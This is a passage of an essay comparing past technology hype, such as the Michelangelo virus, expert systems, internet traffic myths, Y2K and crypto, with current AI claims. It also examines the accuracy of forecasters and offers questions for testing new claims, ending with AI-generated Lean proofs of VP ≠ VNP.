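The financing looks more like that of the fibre boom. The Bank of England said in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. It called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one part could spread to others. Most of the carriers that borrowed to lay fibre went bankrupt, but they were building for traffic that did not exist. The AI companies' sales in 2025, by contrast, were about twice what a group of enthusiasts had forecast. However, a company can increase its sales quickly by selling a service for less than it costs to provide.

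Share prices and capability can move in opposite directions because a share is a claim on future profits, and buyers have already paid for the progress they expect. Suppose an AI company earned $1 billion this year, and investors value it at $60 billion, which is 20 times the $3 billion they expect it to earn next year. If it earns $2 billion instead and investors still value it at 20 times its profits, its value falls by a third to $40 billion, even though its profits have doubled.

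Competition can have the same effect. For example, a company might sell 100 million units of AI work a year for $10 each, at a cost of $6 each, and make $400 million. If its next model is better and cheaper to run, demand might double and the cost fall to $5. But if rivals have improved too and the price falls to $6, the company's profit halves to $200 million, even though its customers get twice as much work for 20% more money. Interest rates also matter, because a profit ten years away is worth less today when rates are high.

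The reverse can also happen, as when shares soared in dot-com companies whose services hardly worked. Prices are therefore poor evidence about capability in either direction. LEAP's experts seemed to see prices as much less predictable than test scores. Late in 2025 the leading AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that this would fall to $13 million or less in 2026, and the same chance that it would rise to $21 million or more.

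Anthropic's initial public offering shows how quickly opinion can change. The company sold shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. Within a week they were trading below that price, but by 4 December, according to *Fortune*, they were about 45% above it.

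## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of the seven episodes, the best-known claim was too high, often by a factor of ten or more. AI has two rows in the table below because people have expected both too much and too little of it. The consultancy INPUT made the most careful numerical forecast for expert systems in *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), which it wrote for software and services companies.

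| Case | Leading claim | Source and interest | Best specialist figure at the time | Outcome | Claim ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelangelo virus, 1992 | 5 million PCs infected | John McAfee, who sold antivirus software | 10,000 at most (Charles Rutstein) | Perhaps 90,000 infected; 2,000 to 10,000 lost data | About 55 for infections, at least 500 for damage |
| Expert systems, 1980s | A $4 billion market | Market analysts, who sold such forecasts | $885 million by 1990 (INPUT) | About $400 million | 10 |
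| Internet traffic, 1997 to 2001 | Doubling every 100 days | UUNet, which sold network capacity | Doubling about once a year (Coffman and Odlyzko) | Doubling about once a year | 2,000 to 3,000 by the end of 2000 |
| Year 2000 problem | 70% chance of a worldwide recession | Edward Yardeni of Deutsche Bank, who gained publicity | Loss of 0.2% or 0.3% of American output | No recession in 2000 | None |
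| Virtual worlds, 2007 | 80% of active Internet users in one by the end of 2011 | Gartner, which sold advice | No number, but Stephen Downes saw "no chance" of active use on that scale | 4% of adult American users in 2010 | 20 |
| Cryptocurrency | Bitcoin at $1 million by the end of 2020 | John McAfee, who promoted tokens | None reliable | $29,000 | 34 |
| AI, claim of 2024 | Probably cleverer than any single human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk, who runs an AI company | Five to ten years for human-level AI (Demis Hassabis, who also runs one) | Did not happen | None |
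| AI, sales in 2025 | $16 billion for three leading companies | Median of 421 forecasters, mostly enthusiasts | The same figure | $30.4 billion | 0.5 |

These ratios are hard to compare. The traffic figure depends on how long the mistake lasted, since the error grew every year. The table also selects for famous claims, and startling claims become famous more easily than dull ones, so it can't show how often people exaggerate about computing in general.

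INPUT's forecast was itself too high. It expected customers' spending on AI software and services from suppliers to grow by 50% a year from $115 million in 1985. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put such sales at just over $200 million in North America in 1993, and at about a third of a $900 million world market. INPUT's figure for 1990 was therefore at least three times what suppliers were earning even three years later. INPUT made this forecast despite knowing that one software package could cost $80,000, that the workstation to run it cost another $30,000, and that knowledge engineers were scarce.

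### How false numbers arise

People often mistook one quantity for another, as when UUNet's executives talked about capacity and listeners heard traffic, but they rarely made numbers up. This mistake usually inflates the figure, because a company can easily count its lines or registered accounts and likes to publish the total, while finding out what customers do with them takes more work and gives a smaller number.

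Virus incidents and infected machines are just as easy to confuse. Kephart and White found that while the companies in IBM's sample were first setting up their defences, only 12% of incidents involved more than five PCs, but those incidents accounted for 59% of the infected machines. A survey that missed a few large outbreaks would have got the number of infected machines badly wrong, even if it had counted almost every incident.

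People who do the measuring make this mistake too, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its 23% figure for rapid AI progress. Readers found that error within days because they could see the wording of the question, whereas hardly anyone outside UUNet could see what the company was counting.

A growth figure can also come from a short spurt that people assume continued for years. Internet traffic grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, and executives were still quoting similar rates in 2000. The spurt seems to have changed who exaggerated. Odlyzko heard, and was still trying to confirm, that before the spurt, engineers at one large carrier used to double the marketing department's forecasts. At the peak of the bubble, the marketers were demanding twice the capacity that the engineers thought necessary.

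Promoters also make their own estimates, and McAfee's figure of five million infected machines is the clearest example. Rosenberger's timeline shows that two weeks before Reuters carried it, McAfee had told another news agency that Michelangelo accounted for about 6,000 reports in 1991. Each report stood for a site, which might have one infected machine or 100. Even at 100 machines a site, the total would be 600,000. Five million would have required an average of more than 800 a site, unless most infected sites had reported nothing, which nobody could check.

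Finally, people repeat a figure until its origin is lost. The introduction to the Commerce Department's 1998 report gave a traffic figure without naming UUNet as its source, and the Associated Press then credited the figure to "the government". The figure went wrong in all four ways, which may be why so many careful people believed it.

### Where the certainty trough fits

Some of the cases closely fit MacKenzie's curve, in which the people who rely on a technology are surer of it than those who produce the data. Engineers at the large carriers doubted the 100-day figure, while analysts and executives depended on it. At the Australian stock exchange, staff rated the blockchain project "red" while the company told investors that it was progressing well. But the managers may have known better, and if so, they were misleading investors rather than sincerely certain themselves.

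Klaus Brunnstein is an exception, since he ran a university virus laboratory and still gave the highest estimates of all. Feigenbaum, who built expert systems and promoted them harder than anyone, is another. Today's AI researchers are apparently also an exception, since they expect more of their technology than the public does.

Brunnstein and Feigenbaum look less odd if "distance" means distance from the data behind a particular claim. Brunnstein knew how viruses worked, but nothing suggests that he had a representative sample of PCs, and Feigenbaum had hardly any data from companies. Both men were about as far from the evidence on their questions as a well-informed journalist. But if people can choose afterwards which data matter, they can make the curve fit anything. To test it fairly, they would have to decide in advance what the claim is about and who has measured that.

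AI researchers are harder to compare with MacKenzie's pattern, because he described how certain people are, while most surveys of AI record how much they expect. The pattern holds up fairly well for certainty. METR's interval for one model ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and its staff were very unsure how to read Anthropic's internal evidence. Many people who quote METR's graph extend it by years and give no range. The public, which is furthest from the research, expects less from AI than specialists do, perhaps partly because it distrusts the companies that make the claims. A proper test would compare how wide a range each group gives, but the published comparisons are mostly of medians.

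### What specialists did about it

Specialists who disagreed with the headlines tried several ways to be heard, and telephoning was the quickest. On 4 March 1992, two days before Michelangelo's trigger date, the Associated Press changed the emphasis of its stories after outraged virus experts called, according to Rosenberger. Rick Gladstone, an editor at the agency, later told Smith that its "big oversight" had been to quote the figure of five million in its early stories. The calls came too late to stop people queuing for antivirus software, which was fortunate for those whose machines had the virus. Ross Greenberg, who had written one of the antivirus programs, thought reporters had no use for anyone who just told people to make a backup, and he took an unscheduled four-day holiday instead.

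Publishing measurements did more good in the long run than at the time. Coffman and Odlyzko published their estimate in October 1998, but companies kept laying fibre for more than two years. Odlyzko needed a meeting and the company's own data to change minds at AT&T. Clay Shirky got faster results with Second Life because any reporter could ask the company his question about returning users, and one soon did. Gartner still made its 80% forecast a few months later.

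Who did the measuring also mattered. By 1993, according to a Virus Bulletin article, people saw the antivirus industry's predictions as "self-serving at best". For that reason, the article used a survey of British programmers conducted without any input from vendors. White and colleagues at IBM, itself a vendor, politely hoped that others in the industry would stop claiming to understand how common viruses were when they did not.

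Panels mostly reached other specialists. The speakers in Austin in 1984 foresaw much of what went wrong with expert systems, and McDermott and colleagues published the transcript the next year. But the company presidents who worried Roger Schank were unlikely to read a magazine for AI researchers, and the market for Lisp machines lasted until 1987. The association that held the Austin panel, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tried again in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research that covered 17 topics. One of the video panels that followed, announced in AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026), was about the gap between perception and reality.

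The 26 technologists who wrote to Congress about cryptocurrency in 2022 got wide press coverage, and 20 human rights activists wrote an opposing letter. The stablecoin law of 2025 included the power to freeze tokens, which the technologists might have welcomed, but its sponsors wanted the industry to grow, and there is no sign that the technologists' letter influenced them. The technologists were at a disadvantage because they offered a judgement about what the technology was good for. Legislators could find equally qualified people who disagreed, many of them employed by an industry with far more money to spend on politics.

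Founding an organisation took specialists longer, but the organisation lasted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Steve Jackson Games, a publisher whose computers the Secret Service had seized during the hacker raids of 1990, and in 1993 a federal court ruled against the Secret Service. For the Year 2000 problem, governments and the UN set up the organisations. The share of Americans who expected major problems fell from 34% to 7% in the year when these organisations reported most often, although the lack of any serious failure during 1999 must have helped. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute now repeat their measurements of AI every few months, so reporters know where to get a current figure.

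### Why corrections are slow

A correction has to change an expectation that people are already acting on. The sociology of expectations, a branch of research on science and technology, studies how forecasts affect the people who hear them. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines technological expectations as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". "Real-time" is the important part, because people hire, lend and choose research topics today based on what they think will happen later. Brown and Michael argued in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that many technical ventures get their momentum from such promises, especially before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful and investors have to keep paying.

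Harro van Lente, one of Borup's co-authors, had earlier described how a promise turns into an obligation, which he called a promise-requirement cycle. Researchers promise something general, a funder adopts the promise as a goal, and the goal becomes a requirement with a budget and a staff. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme went through these steps. Once Robert Cooper had won the money by promising military applications, the engineers had to try to build them, and anyone who lowered expectations also threatened people's jobs.

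People can also use one expectation as evidence for another. INPUT's list of reasons the AI market would grow began with the American belief that Japan's Fifth Generation project was a threat. People who recognize that a claim is false may still be harmed by it. Global Crossing planned for the right amount of traffic but went bankrupt along with its rivals.

False expectations are also sometimes useful. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko acknowledged that the traffic myth had probably done some good by persuading people that data networks needed new planning methods, although the true growth rate would have justified the same conclusion.

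Odlyzko uses the term "information viscosity" for the slow spread of important facts, even when nobody is hiding them. In his second example, from the late 1990s, the better-informed engineers knew that most data networks were nearly empty most of the time, while senior managers and most researchers thought they were congested. An engineer who wanted an upgrade would say that the network was 80% full and losing 20% of its data packets, without explaining that these figures were for the busiest hour on one important link. "Few people were lying," Odlyzko wrote, but many had an incentive to leave their superiors mistaken. He relied on what a self-selected group of engineers remembered a decade later, but their account agrees with what he had seen himself at AT&T.

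People can also lose faith in one product and keep the broader hope. Most companies had given up on Second Life by 2008, yet in 2022 Gartner was forecasting mass use of a metaverse. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found that hype took different courses in Internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which is a further reason to doubt that disappointment follows a fixed timetable.

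Journalists could speed up corrections, but a lot of technology reporting starts with the companies. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of articles about AI in six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles took their cue from a company's product, initiative or announcement, according to Nielsen's later summary, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These counts don't measure accuracy, though the researchers also judged that the coverage often amplified self-interested claims. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) points to a likely cause. Brazil's specialist technology sites publish an average of 50 articles a day each, and reporters in a hurry rely on material from public relations agencies.

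*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American stories about AI stress caution more than stories from elsewhere, although the difference shrinks considerably once the researchers account for how negative North American news is in general. This is consistent with Americans' modest expectations of AI. Company announcements may determine what reporters write about but not what readers believe.

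### Direction, size and timing

A forecast can be wrong about where a technology is heading, how big it will become, or when. Sceptical specialists made most of the mistakes about direction. Clifford Stoll thought people would not shop or read the news online, and Robert McHenry thought Wikipedia's articles would get worse with editing. Both described real faults and assumed that nobody would fix them. Promoters seldom get the direction wrong, because they usually predict that something already growing will keep growing. Gartner was an exception with virtual worlds, which it expected to grow, but American teenagers' use of them turned out to be flat.

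Errors of magnitude came from promoters and the people who repeated their figures. The main exception is the specialists who expected 2% or 3% of embedded chips to fail in 2000. Their estimates were too high by a factor of at least 2,000, and they based them on almost no test results.

Builders made their worst errors on timing. Herbert Simon was roughly right about chess and theorems, but they took four times as long as he predicted, and Schank extended his own deadline from ten years to fifty. AI specialists now tend to expect progress to take longer than it does. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to take five years to reach a coding score that it reached shortly after the survey closed.

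The people who took measurements made the fewest errors, but they also made the fewest forecasts. In 1995, IBM's virus researchers correctly predicted that networks would matter, but did not foresee that Word documents would spread the next common virus within months. The general public mostly took its figures from others, but it was often less wrong than investors. For example, by December 1999 only 7% of Americans expected major Year 2000 problems, and more than 80% have never bought or used cryptocurrency.

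If a quantity keeps growing, an estimate that is too high for its date can become accurate later. The myth about American Internet traffic implied 64 million terabytes a month at the end of 2000, when the true figure was about 27,500. If traffic had kept doubling every year, it would have reached the mythical level about 11 years late. The prediction that the Michelangelo virus would infect five million PCs would not have come true with more time.

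### What sets AI apart

Growing sales set today's AI apart less than one might think. The Commerce Department estimated in the early 1990s that 70% to 80% of the 500 largest American companies used AI to some degree, and AI suppliers' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. Four of the leading suppliers nevertheless lost $106 million on sales of $473 million over those years. The industry was unprofitable then despite wide adoption and rising sales, and it could be again, although the three companies in the last row of the table sold about 150 times as much in 2025 as all the North American suppliers did in 1993.

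Comparing the headlines with measurements lowered people's expectations for viruses, Internet traffic and Second Life, but with AI it has more often raised them, at least for work that a computer can check. The superforecasters have raised their expectations faster than the experts have. Results on messier work, such as Epoch AI's tests on its own projects, still lower expectations.

The cases also differ in who gave the warnings. McAfee sold protection against the viruses he warned about, and much of the Year 2000 alarm came from firms that sold repairs. Some of the strongest warnings about AI come from people who helped to build it, such as Paul Christiano. A warning from the head of an AI company can also serve as advertising, because it suggests that the company's product is powerful. A researcher with no product to sell has much less of a commercial motive.

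Expectations also influence the outcome more for AI than in the other cases, except bitcoin, whose price depends on them even more directly. Investors who believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days could pay for fibre, but they could not make people send more data. Companies that believed in expert systems could hire knowledge engineers, but the engineers still had to elicit rules from specialists a few at a time. Money spent on AI buys computing power, and more computing power has so far made the models better. High expectations therefore bring about part of what they predict, and a loss of confidence could slow the technology down.

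Finally, AI now does some of the work of improving AI. METR attributed most of the recent speedup at Anthropic to this, based on evidence that isn't public. Nothing comparable happened in the earlier cases. DEC's engineers, for example, had to write, check and replace XCON's rules themselves for as long as the company used it.

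## How far past hype helps in judging a new claim

People often use the earlier cases to judge AI, most commonly by way of cryptocurrency. In 2023 David Gerard and the journalist Amy Castor, who had covered crypto together, wrote that the AI boom was much the same swindle, often with the same people running it. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Promoters said blockchains would transform business, and for the most part they didn't.
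2. Promoters, including some of the same people, now say that AI will transform business.
3. AI resembles blockchains in whatever made blockchains disappoint.
4. So AI will probably disappoint too.

People who argue from blockchain to AI usually don't say that the two technologies are alike, although their conclusion depends on it. Most companies had no use for a blockchain because an ordinary database already did the job, but an ordinary database can't write software or prove theorems, as some AI programs can. Some of the same people promoted both technologies, which is a good reason to distrust what they say about AI but weak evidence about AI itself.

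Arguing from past hype works well when the new claim closely resembles an old one. Gartner's 2022 forecast of mass use of a metaverse concerned almost the same product as its failed 2007 forecast. Anyone who remembered that most newcomers to Second Life had left within weeks had a specific reason to doubt the 2022 forecast.

Promoters use the same argument in reverse. They say that Clifford Stoll laughed at online shopping in 1995 and was wrong, so people who laugh at Web3 are wrong too. But people have also laughed at many things that later failed.

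### Which cases people remember

Lists of past hype consist mostly of disappointments, because people stop calling a technology hype once it succeeds. They also rarely include forecasts that were far too low. According to an often repeated story, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s that about 900,000 people would be using mobile phones by 2000. The United States alone had more than 100 million subscribers by the end of that year.

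Even a wild investment boom can turn out well. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, described the British railway mania of the 1830s, which came before the more famous one of the 1840s. Share prices soared in 1835 and 1836 and then crashed. Investors had bought their shares by instalments, paying perhaps £2 at first for a £50 share, and the company could demand the rest a few pounds at a time. The companies kept doing so through a depression and a banking crisis, and most lines cost about twice the original estimate. By the end of 1843 investors had put in about £70 million, when Britain's annual output was around £500 million.

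For years the railway investment looked like a disaster. In January 1840 the stock market valued a large group of railways at £14.9 million, though shareholders had paid £18.0 million into them. (The group excludes three well-established lines that were doing better.) Some shareholders paid other people to take their shares so they could escape the remaining instalments. Once the lines opened, dividends rose. A group of 52 railways was paying 4.3% on the money invested by early 1843 and 7.3% by July 1847, while government bonds yielded about 3% at the end of 1844. Promoters had exaggerated by promising 10% to 15%, but the investment was still profitable.

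Railway sceptics had good reason to worry about costs. In 1836 John Stuart Mill thought it "absurd" to expect both the Great Western Railway and the London and Southampton to pay, and the economist John Ramsay McCulloch doubted that half the railway projects would. But by the end of 1843 both of the railways Mill named were paying very well, and he went on to invest in the railway mania of the 1840s.

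Odlyzko then looked for the 1830s mania in well-known books on bubbles and found that most of them omitted or misdescribed it. Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* covers only booms that ended in a financial crisis, which excludes successful ones. The investment manager Jeremy Grantham studied 28 manias and found that prices had returned to their trend every time. Railway share prices also returned to their trend, but Grantham's method doesn't measure what the money built or what it earned afterwards.

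One success doesn't show that manias usually pay, and Odlyzko acknowledges that some readers will call it the exception that proves the rule. The success also misled investors in 1845, who knew that the critics of the previous boom had been wrong and felt encouraged to put money into a worse one.

### What publicity is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under this rule, a burst of publicity should change someone's mind about a claim according to how much more often such publicity occurs when a claim is true than when it is false.

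The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Of 1,000 new technologies, 200 will come into wide use and 800 will not. In their early years, 90% of the successes and 80% of the failures attract heavy publicity. An independent group then tests whether each publicised technology does what its makers say, and 80% of the successes pass but only 10% of the failures do.

| | Will succeed | Will fail | Chance of success |
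|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Heavily publicised | 180 | 640 | 22% |
| Publicised, and passed the independent test | 144 | 64 | 69% |
| Publicised, and failed the independent test | 36 | 576 | 6% |

Publicity raises the chance of success by only two percentage points, because it is nearly as common among failures. It would count against a technology only if failures were publicised more often than successes. Even if we swap the two figures, so that 90% of failures and 80% of successes are publicised, the chance of success falls only to 18%. Calling a technology overhyped is therefore almost as weak an argument against it as widespread publicity is for it.

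The independent test matters far more, because successes pass it eight times as often as failures. A demonstration staged by the makers is weaker evidence. If 60% of failures could also pass one, passing would raise the chance of success from 22% to only 27%.

Past hype should inform the starting figure in this calculation. A sceptic who has studied many failed technologies might begin at 5% instead of 20%, and an enthusiast at 50%. After the publicity and a passed independent test, the sceptic should be at 32% and the enthusiast at 90%, both much more confident than before, though they will still disagree.

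The test also has to measure what the claim is about. XCON's success at configuring computers, for instance, was hardly any evidence that expert systems could do other expert work. Several tests of nearly the same skill should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

### How accurate forecasters have been

Another version of the argument doubts the forecasters rather than the technology. The economist Tyler Cowen responded to claims about AI's long-run importance by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned against looking only at those who became famous for being right. Holden Karnofsky (2022) replied in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, for which he had the research firm Arb Research score the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

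Others had already scored more serious forecasts. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported eight judges' assessments of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by 2000 in a 1967 book. For the Pentagon, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked predictions from many sources. One of the team, Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, later did the same for predictions made at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. Two officials of the US Army Research Laboratory, Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu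 scored forecasts by people on Wikipedia's list of futurists.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Judges' average rating | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 on technology | Event came within 30% of the predicted interval | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, ten or more years ahead | The same | 35% |
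| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere, with part marks | 76% |
| Luu | Ray Kurzweil, Patrick Dixon, Michio Kaku | Came true as written | 7%, 10%, 3% |
| Karnofsky | Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein | Came true, also graded for difficulty | About 50%, about 50%, 35% |

Under the 30% rule, a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 is right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

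These rates depend as much on the scoring as on the forecasters. Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, has claimed to be right 86% of the time, and an admirer supported the claim by citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu scored the same list and got 7%. Kott and Perconti's 76% is high partly because they counted a prediction as right no matter how early the technology arrived. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, used only judges who worked for the Army, and left out important technologies that nobody had predicted.

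The rates also don't show how hard the predictions were. Mullins found a 1964 forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but American soldiers had carried one, the bazooka, since 1942. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes that most old forecasts came without a stated probability, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who got half of them right was overconfident or had judged the odds well.

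Kahn and Wiener are an exception. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, noted that they also published a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept odds of up to five to one. They must therefore have given each of their 100 main forecasts more than an 83% chance. The judges thought about 45% of the 100 had come true. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

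That supports a moderate form of Cowen's doubt. A reader in 1967 who cut "very likely" to "about even" would have done well, while one who dismissed the whole list would have missed business computing and satellite television. Karnofsky argues that today's forecasts about AI deserve more trust than Asimov's because people have put far more work into them. That may be so, but the forecasters in the 2022 tournament also worked hard and did not beat simple trend lines.

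Luu's results point the other way, and a forum post titled *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* cited them as evidence against present-day long-range predictions. But the futurists Luu assessed were mostly writers of popular books full of bold claims, so the results are a better guide to such books than to careful forecasting.

Three of the studies found that people forecast computing more accurately than other fields. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Fye and colleagues found the same advantage for computers and robots. Among Kott and Perconti's military forecasts, those about gathering and handling information scored 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so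 forecasters could extend an existing trend. This somewhat supports AI forecasts that extend a measured trend.

### What accurate forecasters did differently

Extrapolating a past trend is not enough to judge a new claim, because the trend may stop. In *Future Shock* (1970), the futurist Alvin Toffler listed rising travel speeds, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit, and invited readers to imagine what came next. Airline passengers now travel no faster than they did in 1970. Luu thinks Toffler tended to pick trends just as they were about to stop.

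For comparison, Luu looked at people who had predicted well. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and then Google, made nine checkable predictions about software in 2004 and got about half of them right as written. In internal memos in the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft managers foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other programs, as Windows was. These people knew their subjects in detail and looked for their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought readers had graded his predictions too generously. The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about, and afterwards they counted their successes and forgot the rest.

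The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record, having won all 23 of his bets. But he mostly waits for somebody to make an overconfident claim and then bets against it. This strategy avoids errors, but someone using it will never predict a great change before most people can see it coming.

Luu chose the accurate group from memory because they had been right, so the comparison can't prove that knowledge made them accurate. Luu also gives the counterexample of Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates and had equally good information, but said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining a significant share of the market.

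The larger studies tried to compare forecasting methods rather than individual forecasters. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on opinion. Expert judgment was best for predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best for predicting when. In Mullins's sample, forecasts from numerical trends were right 48% of the time and those from expert panels 16%. However, almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the gap may reflect that report more than expert forecasting in general.

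### Amara's saying

Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, is credited with the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. A book chapter called *The Perils of Prediction* attributes the short-run overestimate to press coverage, which creates expectations that a new technology can't meet.

If Amara was right, the dates in short-range forecasts should mostly be too early and those in long-range forecasts too late. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters' dates were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins, who looked only at long-range forecasts, also found no bias in either direction.

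Both studies could measure a forecast's error only if the event had happened. If the predicted date has passed without the event, the forecast was too early by an unknown amount, so the studies left it out. Counting such forecasts would shift the results towards "too early", even in the long run, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the second half of Amara's law.

Amara's saying is about a technology's effects more than its arrival date, since a technology can arrive on time and matter more than anyone expected. The Internet fits the saying well, since investors lost fortunes in 2000 and several billion people are now online. Virtual worlds don't fit, because they have disappointed twice. Amara's claim that people overestimate short-term effects doesn't hold for recent AI forecasts, since specialists have often expected too little even a year ahead.

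The saying mostly holds for technologies that succeeded after a slow start, which nobody can identify until later. Gartner's curve has the same weakness.

*Futurism's Track Record*, a post on an online forum, suggests a different pattern. Its author has the impression, from reading old predictions and histories of invention, that futurists judge fairly well what will become possible but expect it too soon, while respectable opinion badly underestimates what will become possible. If that is right, different people make the two errors, rather than the same people making them in different periods. Simon and Stoll fit this pattern, though it is based on an impression rather than a count.

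### Questions to ask of a new claim

Since neither history nor a saying can pick out the claims that will hold up, a reader has to examine the claim itself. These questions would have exposed most of the false numbers in the earlier cases:

- **Who measured it, and can outsiders check the figure?**
- **In what unit?** UUNet's capacity, for example, was not traffic.
- **Who gains if people believe it?**
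- **What does it imply if extended?** This is how Odlyzko exposed the traffic myth.
- **What would refute it, and by when?**

One claim that fails comes from a 2001 essay by Kurzweil. He wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. People would then gain years of life faster than they used them up.

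Kurzweil could have used official statistics, but as Luu points out, they did not support the essay. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Life expectancy at birth was also the wrong measure, because it rises quickly when fewer children die. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which shows little about how long old people can live. The claim was a striking example of the general law of accelerating progress that Kurzweil's books and essays promoted. Over the decade, it required the American rate to rise fivefold, although life expectancy had been growing at a steady or slowing rate since 1950.

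The claim does well only on the last question, because it had a number and a date. American life expectancy rose by less than two years over the following decade. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

The claim that AI proved VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, passes. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof written by AI, and OpenAI followed with another, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in his blog post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The theorem is that as a square table of numbers grows, the additions and multiplications needed to compute its permanent eventually outnumber any fixed power of the table's size. The permanent is calculated in the same way as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus.

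Both companies also released their proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small core program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone can rerun the check. The unit is equally clear, because the program either accepts the whole proof or rejects it. People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions to make sure they match what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, but these are far shorter than the proof.

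Both companies had a lot to gain, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading only four days earlier. But unlike UUNet's traffic figures, the proofs are open to outsiders, and the check gives the same result whoever runs it. A critic could try to refute the claim by looking for a wrong definition, an extra assumption among the axioms, or a fault in Lean's core.

On the question about extension, the proofs show that AI can solve some problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but not that it can do everything a mathematician does. In their September 2026 declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can solve major problems but called this only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. A company that cited the proofs to show that its model could replace a research department would be making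 a different claim, which Lean cannot check.
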